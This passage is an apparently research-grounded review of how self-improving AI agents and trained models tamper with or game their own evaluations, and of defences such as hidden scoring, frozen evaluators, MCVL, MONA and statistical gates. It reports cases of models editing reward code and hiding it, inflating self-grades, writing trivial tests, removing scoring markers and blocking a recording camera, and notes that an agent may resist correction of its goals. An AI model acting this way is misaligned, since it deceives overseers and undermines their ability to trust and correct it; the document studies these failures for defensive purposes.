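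The formula fails because Luna's error rates are per edit and the tampering rates are per iteration. *Catching One in Five* (2026) warns against this kind of mismatch when correcting a judge's figures. An iteration can contain many edits, and a single false alarm counts the whole iteration as tampered. If Luna wrongly flagged each harmless edit 6.3% of the time, independently, an iteration with three harmless edits would have an 18% chance of being wrongly counted as tampered. The chance would be 62% with 15 edits and 85% with 29.

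These figures are close to the published rates for AFlow, the Darwin Gödel Machine and ADAS. In the worst case, false alarms alone could produce the whole pattern, and the systems would differ only in how much code they change at a time. False alarms probably explain less than that, because the planted harmless edits were designed to resemble tampering, and ordinary edits should cause fewer false alarms. Luna also misses about a quarter of planted tampering, which lowers its rates. Still, the comparison between systems is weak evidence about which of them tampers more. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) notes more generally that a difference in a judge's raw scores may come from the judge's errors.

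To get better estimates, people would need to label a random sample of whole iterations from each system and measure Luna's errors on it. Until somebody does this, the audit gives good reason to suspect that developers overlook many questionable edits, but its percentages could be far from the true ones.

Zhang and colleagues, who developed the Darwin Gödel Machine, found no evidence of harmful or malicious behaviour in their own review and considered the changes mostly aimed at better coding, whereas Luna found tampering in 63.1% of iterations. Some of this gap must come from false alarms, but the two reviews also used different criteria. A careless change to a log can break one of the seven obligations without being malicious, so a reviewer looking for malice has no reason to report it.

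Missed edits are also a problem if a developer uses such an auditor as a gate. If a run produced ten tampering edits and Luna had an independent 74.9% chance of catching each, it would catch all ten only about 6% of the time. The loop could then build on any edits that Luna missed.

### From flattery to reward tampering

The audit covers agents with frozen weights. During training, developers can also give a model access to the code that calculates its reward. Changing that code is called reward tampering.

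Anthropic's *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024) describes an early experiment on whether milder forms of gaming lead a model to tamper with its own reward. The researchers trained a model on a series of tasks, each of which allowed more serious cheating than the last. In the first, the model could earn reward by echoing a user's political views. In a later one, it could alter a checklist to hide unfinished work. Finally, the researchers gave the model a version of its own code, where it could raise its reward by editing the reward function. They never trained it in this last setting.

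The model tampered with its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials, or about 0.14%. In seven of them it also altered a file to hide the tampering. A model trained only to be helpful never tampered in 100,000 trials. The first model's rate would have produced about 137 cases in that many trials, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

Common safety training that rewards a model for being helpful, honest and harmless didn't significantly change how often it tampered. Training it not to flatter reduced tampering substantially but not to zero. Penalizing mild, visible gaming therefore gave some protection against serious gaming, even though the penalty didn't cover it.

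The setup was artificial. The researchers deliberately rewarded dishonest behaviour, told the model it was in training, and gave it a private place to plan. Anthropic made no claim about how its models of the time would behave in realistic conditions, and those models are now several generations old. However, nothing reinforced the 45 successes. In a live training loop, each would have earned a high reward and made the next more likely.

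### Models that grade themselves

The simplest way to let a model control its evaluation is to use the grade it gives itself as its reward. Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, tested how this affects the model's work. Wireheading means manipulating the measurement of reward instead of doing the task. The term comes from experiments in which rats compulsively stimulated their own brains through electrodes.

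The researchers trained two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, under three conditions. In the first, an outside measure set the reward and the model did not grade its answers. In the second, the model graded each answer from 0 to 1, but the outside measure still set the reward. In the third, the model's grade was the reward. The second and third conditions used the same prompts, so any difference between them comes from using the grade as the reward, not from grading itself.

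Each run lasted 500 rounds on one of three tasks: classifying film reviews as positive or negative, doing single-digit arithmetic, or summarising a news article in one sentence. The outside measure for summaries was ROUGE, which scores word overlap with a reference summary.

The problem was worst on summaries. When Llama's own grade set its reward, the reward climbed to about 0.95 while Llama's accuracy stayed near 0.05. When the outside measure set the reward, reward and accuracy were both about 0.20. Africa and Ting define grade inflation as the average grade minus average accuracy. On summaries, inflation was about 0.92 when the grade set the reward and 0.55 when it didn't. On film reviews, inflation was about 0.20 when the grade set the reward. When the grade didn't set the reward, inflation on reviews and arithmetic was close to zero or negative.

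The 0.55 probably overstates the models' overconfidence. A good summary can get a low ROUGE score because its wording differs from the reference, so a model that fairly gave such a summary 0.7 would appear to inflate its grade. The increase of 0.37 between the two conditions is more informative because both used the same measure.

Africa and Ting also prove that inflation is the best strategy if honest work earns at most r per round on average, with r below 1, and the agent can always claim the full reward of 1 instead. Claiming the full reward gains the agent at least 1 − r immediately and loses it nothing later, since it can do the same next time. The result therefore holds however much the agent values future rewards. For the summaries, r was roughly 0.2, so the model forgoes about 0.8 in reward with each honest grade.

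The proof assumes that manipulation always works and brings the maximum reward. This is true by design when a model sets its own reward, but an agent that first has to find an unguarded log or script may never discover the option. That may be why Anthropic's model tampered in about one trial in 700, while the self-grading models quickly learned to give themselves high marks. Self-grading also broke no rule, so the experiment doesn't show that the models would have disobeyed an instruction to grade fairly.

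Models that inflated their grades didn't always do the task badly. Mistral still got 75% of its arithmetic right while overrating its answers, and a developer who saw only the correct answers might have trusted the grades too. The study covers only two small models and short tasks. Larger models might resist the incentive or exploit it more subtly.

Taking the grade out of the reward removed the immediate incentive to inflate the grade. Africa and Ting warn that this may not be enough for a model that understands what else its grades affect, such as whether developers deploy it. The same problem could arise in a harness loop if developers exclude an agent's self-assessment from its score but read it when they choose which version to keep.

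## How can the evaluation be protected while the agent improves?

The simplest protection is to keep the evaluation out of the agent's reach. *Self-Evolving Agent Harness* (2026) does this by defining the harness to exclude the final assessment, which covers the scoring, the verification of outcomes and the records that determine the result. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) adds a rule that developers adopt an edit only if validation gives enough evidence that the edit raises the average reward on users' tasks.

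This separation is hard to keep when the evaluation depends on ordinary harness code, as it did when a version of the Darwin Gödel Machine removed the markers. A fixed evaluator can also be wrong, and some jobs have no reliable evaluator. Researchers have tried several designs for these situations. The designs differ mainly in how much trusted feedback they need.

### Selecting on a hidden score

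*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* presents AIDE², a system from Weco AI with two loops. In the inner loop, a research agent repeatedly edits a program, such as a script that trains a model, and sees a public score for each attempt. When its budget runs out, it submits one program. In the outer loop, a second agent rewrites the research agent's code. The system grades each rewrite by how well the rewritten agent's submitted programs do on private data, and keeps the rewrite only if it beats the best grade so far.

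A rewrite can change the research agent's prompts, memory, search strategy and way of choosing what to submit. The models, budgets, private data and rule for accepting rewrites stay fixed. In the leap-year example, the repair agent would see the tests for 2023 and 2024, and the system would use tests for 2028 and 2100 to choose between versions of the agent.

Over eight days, the system tried 99 rewrites and accepted seven. The grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, compared with 0.749 for an agent that Weco's engineers had developed over two years. The final agent also matched or beat the human-built one on four outside benchmarks that were not used in the selection.

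The researchers then measured reward hacking on kernels, which were not among the tasks used for selection. They tested 38 pairs, each combining a kernel with a model whose training uses it. A pair counted as a hack if the kernel was more than 2% faster by itself but, in training, either kept less than half of that speedup or crashed. The original agent hacked 55% of the pairs, an intermediate version 39% and the final version 32%. The human-built agent hacked 39%.

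The final agent therefore hacked 12 pairs and the human-built one 15, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The fall from 21 pairs to 12 is more convincing, but it comes from a single line of descent. Weco develops agents of this kind for production use, so it has an interest in a favourable result.

The researchers also did not identify which rewrites reduced the hacking. One candidate is an instruction in the final agent's prompts stating that a private test will score the program and that robust solutions are better. Another rewrite penalised suspiciously high scores, but when the researchers replayed the outside benchmark runs, they found that it had never changed which program the agent chose.

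Repeated selection also leaks information about the hidden data, because the outer-loop agent reads the grades of earlier rewrites before it proposes the next one. It can gradually adapt the code to the private tests without ever seeing them. Luck can also inflate the best grade. If all 99 rewrites were exactly as good as the original, and noise gave the grades a standard deviation of 0.01, the best of the 100 grades would still be about 0.025 above the average. The researchers acknowledge that noise can make the system accept a bad rewrite, which then becomes the basis for later ones. The outside benchmarks are good evidence that the gains weren't all luck.

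The separation in AIDE² was also incomplete. One task's private scoring script crashed on all its test cases whenever a single case failed, and the final agent contains a patch that prevents this. The patch fixed a real fault, but it shows that rewriting the agent could affect private scoring. A patch that silently skipped failed cases might look similar, so a person should review any edit that could affect scoring.

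### Letting the agent repair a faulty check

Preventing changes to a faulty check also preserves its faults. *Harness-Aware Self-Evolving* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) argues for allowing some edits to the evaluation. Its system, HASE, trains the weights of a small model, Qwen3-8B, and lets the model edit selected files in its harness.

In some tasks, those files include a local evaluator, which scores every attempt during training. The model can't edit the real-world evaluator, which defines whether a solution is valid and which HASE consults only occasionally. For the repair agent, the local evaluator could be the two visible tests, and the real-world evaluator a larger set of hidden ones. Repairs to the local evaluator follow a fixed procedure:

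1. The model trains for one phase on scores from the local evaluator.
2. HASE sends a selection of its solutions to the real-world evaluator.
3. If the two evaluators disagree about a solution, HASE adds it to a set of mismatches.
4. The model can then earn reward for editing the local evaluator, in proportion to how many more mismatches the edit resolves.
5. HASE keeps an edit only if it resolves more mismatches without breaking cases that the local evaluator already handled correctly.

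If the repair agent adds its special line for 2024, the program passes the visible tests but fails the hidden test for 2028. The agent can now earn reward by adding a test for 2028, but not by making the tests more lenient, unless they have been rejecting programs that the real-world evaluator accepts.

*Harness-Aware Self-Evolving* tests this on circle packing, where the model must place circles inside a square without overlaps. At first, the local evaluator did not check whether circles overlapped or crossed the edges of the square. The model exploited this to score 35.46 with a solution that the real-world evaluator scored 0. After HASE accepted an edit that added both checks, the two evaluators agreed on a score of 2.607. The model then found a smaller gap, because the local evaluator tolerated overlaps of up to 10⁻⁸ while the task allowed only 10⁻¹². A second repair closed that gap,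 and the final score of 2.635983 matched the best result of AlphaEvolve, an earlier program-search system.

In another geometry problem, the researchers compared a model that kept training after they repaired the evaluator with one that had frozen weights. The repair stopped the cheat in both cases, but the model that kept training reached a valid score of 0.036, compared with 0.022 for the frozen one. A better check can therefore stop a cheat from succeeding without making the agent able to solve the problem legitimately.

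These problems suit the method unusually well because a short program can check the geometry exactly, so the researchers could have used the real-world evaluator throughout. HASE would be more useful where the real check is slow or expensive, but developers could then check fewer solutions, and a cheat might go undetected for longer. Each mismatch also reveals something about the hidden check, and an agent that learns about the 2028 test could add a special case for that year. Luo and colleagues accept that agreement on the known mismatches doesn't guarantee correct scores in future. They kept the evaluator fixed in a task on predicting financial returns because they consider such evaluators too complex or risky to repair automatically.

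### Replacing an evaluator under controlled conditions

HASE assumes that somebody can reliably check any solution. Nobody has a program that does this for scientific papers, but there are records of which papers human reviewers accepted. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) uses such records to anchor evaluators that improve alongside the agents they judge.

Each version in the system's archive contains agents that do the work, evaluators that grade it, and a further agent that edits the code of both. That agent can edit its own code too. The scoring and orchestration code stays fixed, as do the trusted labels. The search proceeds in epochs:

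1. One evaluator stays frozen throughout the epoch and grades the work of every version.
2. Meanwhile, the system develops rival evaluators and tests them on the anchor.
3. At the end of the epoch, a rival replaces the frozen evaluator only if it does better on the anchor.
4. The system erases every score that depended on the old evaluator. It grades older versions again only when the search returns to them.

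Freezing the judge during an epoch stops a version of the agent from raising its score by weakening the judge. Erasing old scores when the judge is replaced prevents unfair comparisons between versions. Suppose a lenient judge accepted 90% of one version's repairs, and its stricter successor accepts 70% of another's. The second version may be better, but a search that kept both scores would rank the first higher. Results from ordinary tests can be kept because the judge doesn't affect them.

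A rival judge could also win through luck on a few examples, so the system compares cautious estimates of each judge's success rate, taken from the low end of the range that the evidence supports. At the 5% level the researchers use in their coding experiment, a judge that is right on 17 of 20 repairs gets an estimate of about 0.67. A judge that is right on 160 of 200 gets about 0.75 and wins, although its raw accuracy is lower.

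Iacob and colleagues prove a limit on how much a replacement can lower the standard. Let Q be an evaluator's exact score on the whole anchor, and suppose every estimate of Q is wrong by at most η. If the evaluator with the highest estimate wins, then

Q(new) ≥ Q(old) − 2η.

The factor of two is there because the new evaluator's estimate may be too high by η while the old one's is too low by η. Suppose the anchor holds many thousands of labelled repairs, the old evaluator is right on 80% of them, and developers estimate accuracy from a random sample of 200. The usual 95% margin of error is about 5.5 percentage points. If η is 5.5 points, the new evaluator could replace the old one while being right on only 69% of the repairs. With a sample of 2,000, the margin falls to about 1.8 points and the lower limit rises to about 76.5%. If developers score every candidate on the whole anchor, η is zero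 and Q can't fall.

The limit applies to each replacement, so losses could add up over several epochs. Keeping the original evaluator among the candidates would prevent this, because the same proof shows that the winner is at most 2η worse than the best candidate.

### When the anchor does not represent the new work

The proof covers only the examples in the anchor. Suppose the anchor contains repairs by human engineers, but 40% of the repair agent's work now consists of a kind of program that no engineer would write. The old judge is right on 80% of each kind. A rival judge is right on 85% of programs like the engineers' and 50% of the new kind. The rival scores higher on the anchor, but its accuracy on the agent's work is 71%, compared with 80% for the old judge.

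The paper-reviewing experiment suggests that this problem is real. The researchers ran a comparison search in which the evaluators never changed, and the best reviewer it produced accepted AI-written papers at 1.42 to 1.91 times the rate of human-written ones. They interpret this as self-preference, a bias towards machine-written work.

To counter it, the system stores the AI-written papers that a replaced reviewer had accepted. Later reviewers earn credit for rejecting those papers as well as for agreeing with the human decisions. The resulting reviewer accepted 32% of the human-written papers and 29–31% of those written by agents from its own search. It agreed with the human decisions 80% of the time.

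Equal acceptance rates for human-written and AI-written papers are fair only if the papers are equally good, and no human reviewer had judged the AI-written ones. The method therefore treats every stored acceptance as a mistake, though some of the papers may have deserved to be accepted. The reviewer also became strict with human authors. Human reviewers had accepted half of the papers in the dataset, so the reviewer's 32% acceptance rate and 80% accuracy imply that it rejected more than a third of the papers they had accepted. It accepted only 10% of the papers by the writing agent from the comparison search, so the rates aren't equal for all AI-written work.

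The table shows how four model reviewers judged papers by the writing agents. The last reviewer is the strict one from the Red Queen search, and the two Red Queen writers differ in how much searching produced them.

| Reviewer | Writer from comparison search | Red Queen writer, similar search cost | Red Queen writer, about five times the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed prompt from earlier work | 1% | 2% | 5% |
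| Reviewer from *Hyperagents* | 12% | 43% | 40% |
| Reviewer from comparison search | 64% | 81% | 86% |
| Strict Red Queen reviewer | 10% | 29% | 31% |
| Average | 21.8% | 38.8% | 40.5% |

The gain doesn't depend on the strict reviewer, since the averages without it are about 26%, 42% and 44%. But all four reviewers are language models, and they may favour the same superficial qualities. The results show that the writing agents learned to satisfy several model reviewers, and human experts would have to judge whether their papers are better science.

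The evidence is stronger where tests can check the work. On DeepSWE, a benchmark of long programming tasks, the Red Queen agent solved 82.1% of held-out tasks, while the best agent from a search with a fixed evaluator solved 75.0%. Both searches used the benchmark's tests, but the Red Queen search also used a code reviewer that improved over time.

Developers could keep an anchor relevant by regularly asking people to label a random sample of the agent's latest work. They would then need to test the old and new evaluators on the same updated anchor, because scores on different sets of examples aren't comparable.

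### Judging a change by present goals

An agent could also protect the evaluation itself by judging each proposed change against its current goals. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) worked out when an ideal agent would do this in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*. They assume the agent can rewrite its utility function, the formula it uses to value outcomes.

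Their example is an agent that plays chess through a text interface and is supposed to value winning. A bug lets it replace its utility function with one that always returns 1, the maximum. Suppose it would win 60 of its next 100 games with its present goal, but only 5 after the replacement, because it would no longer have a reason to play well. The table shows how three kinds of agent would value the choice.

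| Agent | How it values the future | Keep the goal | Replace the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | By whatever goal it will have at the time | 60 | 100 |
| Ignorant | By its present goal, assuming it will play as it does now | 60 | 60 |
| Realistic | By its present goal, allowing for how the change will affect its play | 60 | 5 |

The hedonistic agent makes the replacement, and the ignorant agent is indifferent, so it might do so by accident. Only the realistic agent reliably refuses. Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts will also be optimal under its original utility function. It may still make harmless changes, such as speeding up its code.

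A self-modification loop that scores each new version with that version's own scoring code resembles the hedonistic agent. An edit that makes the scoring code always record an accuracy of 1.0 then looks like a perfect improvement. Scoring the new version with the old code removes this advantage. The Red Queen system does this by freezing its evaluator during an epoch.

The theorem assumes that the agent predicts the effects of its changes and plans perfectly, and that its original utility function is right. If the function is wrong, a realistic agent will resist its developers' attempts to correct it. The theorem also covers only changes to the agent itself. A chess agent that keeps its goal might still tamper with the program that reports who won, just as a repair agent might edit a test log.

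Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski turned the idea into a training method for simple agents, as they describe in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026). The method, MCVL, decides whether an agent should learn from each new experience, which consists of a situation, an action, a reward and the situation that followed. It works as follows:

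1. MCVL copies the agent and trains the copy for a fixed number of steps on past experience.
2. It trains another copy for the same number of steps with the new experience added.
3. It estimates how much reward each copy would earn, using the agent's present models of reward and long-term value. These models stay frozen during the comparison.
4. It admits the new experience unless the copy that learned from it scores lower. Otherwise it discards the experience and restarts the task.

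To save time, MCVL runs these forecasts only when the observed reward differs clearly from the reward that the agent's model predicted.

In one test, an agent is supposed to push a box upwards, but a faulty cell at the bottom gives 5 points each time the agent presses it. An ordinary agent learns to press the cell repeatedly, which moves the box down. MCVL forecasts that learning from the faulty reward would lead to this behaviour. The agent's current models still give a higher score to moving the box upwards, so MCVL discards the experience.

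The researchers tested MCVL on four small grid worlds and three simulated robots, with ten runs of each. Ordinary agents learned to hack the reward. Agents trained with MCVL performed about as well as agents trained on the true reward, although MCVL had no access to that reward.

MCVL's guarantee has the same form as the limit on replacing evaluators. If its estimates are always within ε of the true long-term reward, MCVL rejects any experience that would lower that reward by more than 2ε and accepts any that would raise it by more than 2ε. With an ε of 5 points, an accepted experience could lower the long-term reward by up to 10 points. The guarantee covers one decision at a time, so small losses could accumulate.

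Two weaker variations help explain why the method works. Looking only one training step ahead made the check unreliable, because a single step hardly changes what an agent does. Penalising suspicious experiences worked less well than discarding them, because the penalised experiences stayed in the training data and trained the forecast copies to avoid the hack. The forecasts then no longer showed where a new hacking experience would lead.

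Much of the protection may come from the reward model rather than the forecasts. When the researchers removed the check and froze a reward model trained on clean data, the agent did as well as one trained on the true reward in five of the seven tasks. In one of the other two, removing the check led to reward hacking and a sharp fall in performance.

MCVL needs early experience that contains no hacks, and without it the agents hacked as much as ordinary ones. For the grid worlds, the researchers collected this experience in versions without the opportunity to hack. In a task where a bucket makes every tomato look watered, they also had to supply an accurate model of the world, because MCVL couldn't otherwise distinguish real watering from the illusion. Training on the robot tasks took 1.8 to 4.2 times as long with MCVL. If the agent's current models already assign value to a flawed reward,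 MCVL will accept experiences that exploit it.

### Removing the reward for setting up a cheat

An agent that edits its own evaluation usually cheats in at least two steps, first weakening the check and later collecting a high score. *MONA*, a 2025 Google DeepMind paper by Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, proposes a training method called myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval, which removes the reward for weakening the check.

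Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards an action for everything that follows from it. MONA rewards it only for its immediate result and for an overseer's approval:

reward for an action = immediate reward + approval.

The approval is the overseer's prediction of how useful the action will be later. It can come from a person, a model or a formula, but it must not depend on what actually happens next.

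Suppose the repair agent first writes its own tests and then repairs the program. Correct tests earn a reward of 1, however easy they are, and a repair that passes them earns another 1. The repair passes thorough tests 60% of the time and trivial tests every time. Ordinary training therefore gives the agent an average total of 1.6 for thorough tests and 2 for trivial ones, so it learns to write trivial tests. Under MONA, an overseer might add 0.5 for tests that cover century years and nothing for trivial ones. Thorough tests then earn 1.5 and trivial ones 1, whether or not the later repair passes.

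Farquhar and colleagues ran a similar experiment with Gemini 1.5 Flash. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests. Its measured reward was high, but its programs did badly on thorough hidden tests. With MONA, the measured reward was lower, but the programs did much better on the hidden tests. In a small grid world, ordinary training taught an agent to block the camera that recorded its work so that it could score twice. MONA prevented this.

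MONA protects the evaluation without detecting cheating. A MONA agent provably has an incentive to influence its immediate reward and the overseer's approval, but not its later rewards. The protection disappears if the overseer bases approval on results. For example, an overseer who approved whichever tests had led to the most successful repairs would favour trivial tests again.

The method still allows cheats that succeed in a single step, including misleading the overseer, and it can't remove a habit of cheating that the model acquired in other training. In a harness loop, a similar rule would require an engineer to approve each edit before anyone saw the new version's score. The engineer might still have approved removing the markers, because that edit looked like routine tidying.

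MONA's main drawback is that agents can't learn good strategies that the overseer doesn't recognise. AIDE² could adopt such strategies because it kept any rewrite with a higher hidden grade. Its researchers found the resulting agents hard to interpret and couldn't tell which parts mattered, so an approval rule might have rejected some of those improvements. Farquhar and colleagues propose MONA for future agents whose plans people can't evaluate, where giving up some performance may be worthwhile. They don't recommend it for today's systems, where they consider the risks limited.

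## Which limits remain in principle?

An evaluation kept out of the agent's reach is still incomplete. It scores only some of what developers care about, has to produce a result in limited time, and can't correct an answer that nobody can check. Three papers from 2026 prove theorems about these limits.

### Effort moves towards what the score measures

*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) models an agent that divides limited effort among several qualities of its work. More effort on a quality always improves it, but with diminishing returns. The agent responds to a score that ignores at least one quality.

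Let w be a quality's value to the developers and r its weight in the score. The agent acts as if the quality had this weight:

- λr + (1 − λ)w if the score measures it
- (1 − λ)w if the score ignores it

Here λ, between 0 and 1, is how far the score drives the agent's behaviour, as opposed to the developers' real aims.

Suppose the repair agent has 100 minutes to divide between two equally important qualities, correctness on the years in the tests and correctness on all other years. The score measures only correctness on the tested years. Let w and r both be 1, and let each quality equal the square root of the minutes spent on it. The agent then does best by dividing its time in proportion to the squares of its weights on the two qualities. With λ = 0.5, those weights are 1 and 0.5, so it spends 80 minutes on the tested years and 20 on the others.

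| λ | Minutes on tested years | Minutes on other years | Value to developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ideal) | 50 | 50 | 14.1 |
| 0.5 | 80 | 20 | 13.4 |
| 0.8 | 96 | 4 | 11.8 |
| 0.9 | 99 | 1 | 10.9 |

The proof compares the agent's split of its time with the ideal one. In the best split for any set of weights, an extra minute is worth the same wherever the agent spends it, because otherwise moving a minute would raise the total. Relative to the developers' weights, the agent's weights are lowest for the qualities that the score ignores. If the agent spent more than the ideal time on one of those, it would have to spend more than the ideal time on everything else, which would take more minutes than it has. Unmeasured qualities therefore get too little time, as long as both splits give every quality some. Only the ideal split achieves the highest value, so the agent's work is worth less than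 it could be.

The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom proved the same basic result about employees in 1991, as Wang and Huang acknowledge. The term "reward hacking" sounds more sinister than the behaviour in the example. The agent never cheats or lies, and with λ = 0.5 the loss is only 5%.

A judge that gives one overall score can in principle avoid the problem, although Wang and Huang claim it can't because a single number measures only one quality. If the score added up all the qualities in the right proportions, the agent would divide its effort ideally. A hidden test on a randomly chosen year, for example, returns a single pass or fail but rewards getting every year right. The theorem applies only if some quality doesn't affect the score at all. In practice there nearly always is one, because nobody can write down everything they want from a program.

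The paper also argues that tools make the problem worse, since each pair of tools can interact in ways that need checking. If every pair does, 10 tools create 55 qualities and 100 tools create 5,050. Developers who can check five qualities per tool would cover 91% of them with 10 tools, but only 10% with 100. This calculation gives every quality equal weight. If most interactions hardly matter, or improve along with the qualities the score covers, the loss needn't grow as tools are added.

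Another proposal is to predict the distortion before deployment by dividing the agent's weight on each quality by the developers' weight. A measured quality with a ratio above 1 can get too little effort, although Wang and Huang say it gets too much. Suppose three qualities are equally valuable, the score gives them weights of 1.2, 5 and 0, and λ is 0.5. The first quality has a ratio of 1.1, yet it gets 12 minutes instead of the ideal 33, because 86 go to the quality with a weight of 5.

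The proof does support a weaker prediction, that the quality with the lowest ratio never gets too much effort, so a survey of coverage is useful. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for examining reward models, measures how strongly a model's reward responds to examples of each quality and flags the qualities the reward covers least.

The theorem assumes a fixed evaluation, so it doesn't apply to an agent that can edit its own tests. Wang and Huang conjecture that above some level of capability, an agent that can weaken its evaluation gains more by making its work harder to assess than by improving it.

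Limiting the agent's choices can increase the range of rewards it can't hack. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) calls a substitute reward "unhackable" if no change in behaviour can raise it while lowering the true reward. If the agent can choose any behaviour, the only unhackable substitutes rank behaviours exactly as the true reward does or score them all the same. If it must choose from a finite list, other unhackable substitutes exist, a result that *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates with a corrected technical condition. For example, if three versions of an agent are worth 1, 2 and 3, scoring them 0, 0 and 1 never ranks a worse version above a better one, though it ties the first two. The theorem doesn't show how to find such a score without already knowing the true ranking.

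### No program can recognise every improvement

In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) study self-modification loops in which a program they call a gate decides which new versions to keep. The gate always finishes and either accepts or rejects each proposed version. It is sound if it accepts only improvements, and complete if it accepts every proposed improvement.

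A gate that rejects everything is sound and one that accepts everything is complete, but Moser and colleagues prove that no gate can be both sound and complete for all possible programs. They assume that a program may run for any length of time and contain any code, including a copy of the gate. In their simplest case, a program succeeds if it finishes and outputs 1 on a particular input, and fails otherwise.

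The proof starts with an agent that fails and constructs a new version that defeats the gate:

1. The new version runs the gate's code on a comparison between the old agent and itself.
2. If the gate accepts the new version, the new version outputs 0 and fails.
3. If the gate rejects it, the new version outputs 1 and succeeds.

The gate is wrong either way. It has accepted a failure or rejected an improvement.

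The new version has to give the gate its own complete code. Stephen Kleene's recursion theorem, from the 1930s, guarantees that programs like this exist, even though the requirement looks circular. The lecture notes *self reference* explain that any computing task can be programmed as if the program already had its own description.

Moser and colleagues point out that the result for judging single versions is close to Rice's theorem of 1953. Rice showed that no program can correctly answer, for every program, a non-trivial question about what that program does. But a self-improving system might not need to judge every version. It might only need a search program that finds one improvement in any list of versions that contains one.

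No search program can reliably pick out an improved version of an agent from a list of candidates, even if it can read the code that generates the list. Moser and colleagues construct a list with one new version, followed by endless copies of the old agent. The new version runs the search program and fails if the search picks it. If the search doesn't pick it, the new version succeeds, so the search has missed the only improvement.

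Adding randomness to the gate doesn't help. Suppose a gate flips coins and is wrong at most a third of the time on any version. Another program could run that gate on every possible sequence of flips and take the majority verdict, which would always be right. Such a program can't exist, so the random gate can't exist either.

Hiding the gate's code is a better practical defence, because an agent that can't see the code can't copy it into a new version. But the version that defeats the gate still exists, and an agent might learn to predict the gate from its past decisions. The theorems cover only programs that always finish, so they don't apply to a human reviewer, though a person wouldn't necessarily make fewer mistakes.

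These worst-case results rule out a guarantee that a gate will be right about every possible program. A gate can still be useful, because it could be right about every edit that a real repair agent ever proposes and fail only on some peculiar program that nobody would write.

### Rising scores and falling performance

Time limits make a guarantee possible again. Suppose the gate runs every version on a finite list for at most T steps and counts a job as solved only if the version finishes in time. It will then find a higher timed score if the list contains one. The self-referring version no longer defeats the guarantee, because it runs the gate inside itself, which takes more than T steps, so it runs out of time and scores nothing.

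But the guarantee covers only the timed score, and Moser and colleagues show that the true score can fall while the timed score rises. Suppose a repair agent can solve ten jobs, but too slowly for any of them to count. Each new version solves one more job in time and gets one more job wrong.

| Version | Solved in time | Solved too slowly | Wrong | Timed score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
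| Original | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The gate accepts every version, and after five updates the agent solves half as many jobs as it did at the start. This happens without cheating or self-reference. Moser and colleagues recommend occasionally testing the agent with a longer time limit, which would reveal the jobs it used to solve slowly and now gets wrong.

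The example proves that this decline is possible, but not that it is common. The decline is also limited, because every job solved in time counts toward the true score, which therefore can't fall below the timed score. This limit doesn't apply when the agent can fool the evaluator. For instance, the program with the special line for 2024 passes the visible tests no matter how many other years it gets wrong.

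### Accepting only changes that the system can check

A system can also give up completeness, as Schmidhuber's Gödel machine does by accepting only changes it can prove are improvements. If the proof rules are sound, it never accepts a change that lowers the true score, but some real improvements have no proof. To show that a new version is better, the proof must establish that the old one fails, and the old one may fail by running forever. No finite test can confirm that a program runs forever, and some programs that do cannot be proved to.

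Moser and colleagues show that any gate of this kind misses infinitely many real improvements. This limit is less serious than it sounds because developers don't need every improvement.

Because such proofs are rarely available in practice, Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, replace them with statistical evidence. Their system chooses a new version, freezes it, and compares it with the current version on fresh tasks. It adopts the new version only if the evidence meets a standard that gets stricter with each attempt. On attempt k, the chance of accepting a version that isn't better is at most

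δ / (k(k + 1)).

If δ is 5%, the limit is 2.5% on the first attempt, about 0.8% on the second and about 0.05% on the tenth. These limits never add up to more than 5%, however many attempts there are, so the chance of ever accepting a version that isn't an improvement is at most 5%.

A loose standard for accepting changes makes it very likely that an agent will adopt some that don't help. In one set of 2,000 simulated runs, each with 40 proposals, Wu, Yin and colleagues adopted any version that did better on eight paired tasks. In 76.5% of runs, they adopted at least one change that brought no improvement.

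The stricter standard requires much more testing. Suppose a new version raises the repair agent's success rate by five percentage points, and developers want a 90% chance of accepting it. With one simple test, about 9,500 paired tasks are enough on the first attempt and about 14,700 on the tenth. Confirming a one-point improvement takes 25 times as many. More efficient tests may need fewer, but small improvements will always take many tasks to confirm, and the system will reject many of them.

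The guarantee also covers only the score the developers chose. It holds only if the agent can't change the evaluator, the test data or the record of how much of the 5% the system has used. A version that removed the markers used for scoring, as one did in the Darwin Gödel Machine, would break this condition.

### When rewarding truth rewards honesty

An evaluator can't answer some questions, however much time it has. The Alignment Research Center described this problem in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021). In its example, an AI system predicts what a camera will show if it takes certain actions. Some actions tamper with the camera, so the picture looks fine whatever is happening. The system may represent the tampering internally, but people who see only the picture can't tell whether the system's report is true.

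*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* examines whether rewards can make a system report what it believes. An answer is truthful if it is true, and honest if it is what the agent considers most likely. In the paper's example, a football referee relies on linesmen who judge offside correctly 99% of the time. If he repeats one of their rare mistakes, his call is honest but not truthful. The same is true when another referee overrules a correct report because he wrongly believes his linesmen have taken bribes.

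Suppose an infallible video review checks every call after the match, and the referee earns a reward for each correct one. A referee who is 99% sure a player is offside expects a 99% chance of being right if he calls offside and a 1% chance if he doesn't. The suspicious referee also expects to earn most by giving his best guess, even though it is wrong. Rewarding correct calls therefore gives a referee a reason to say what he believes, although nobody can see his beliefs.

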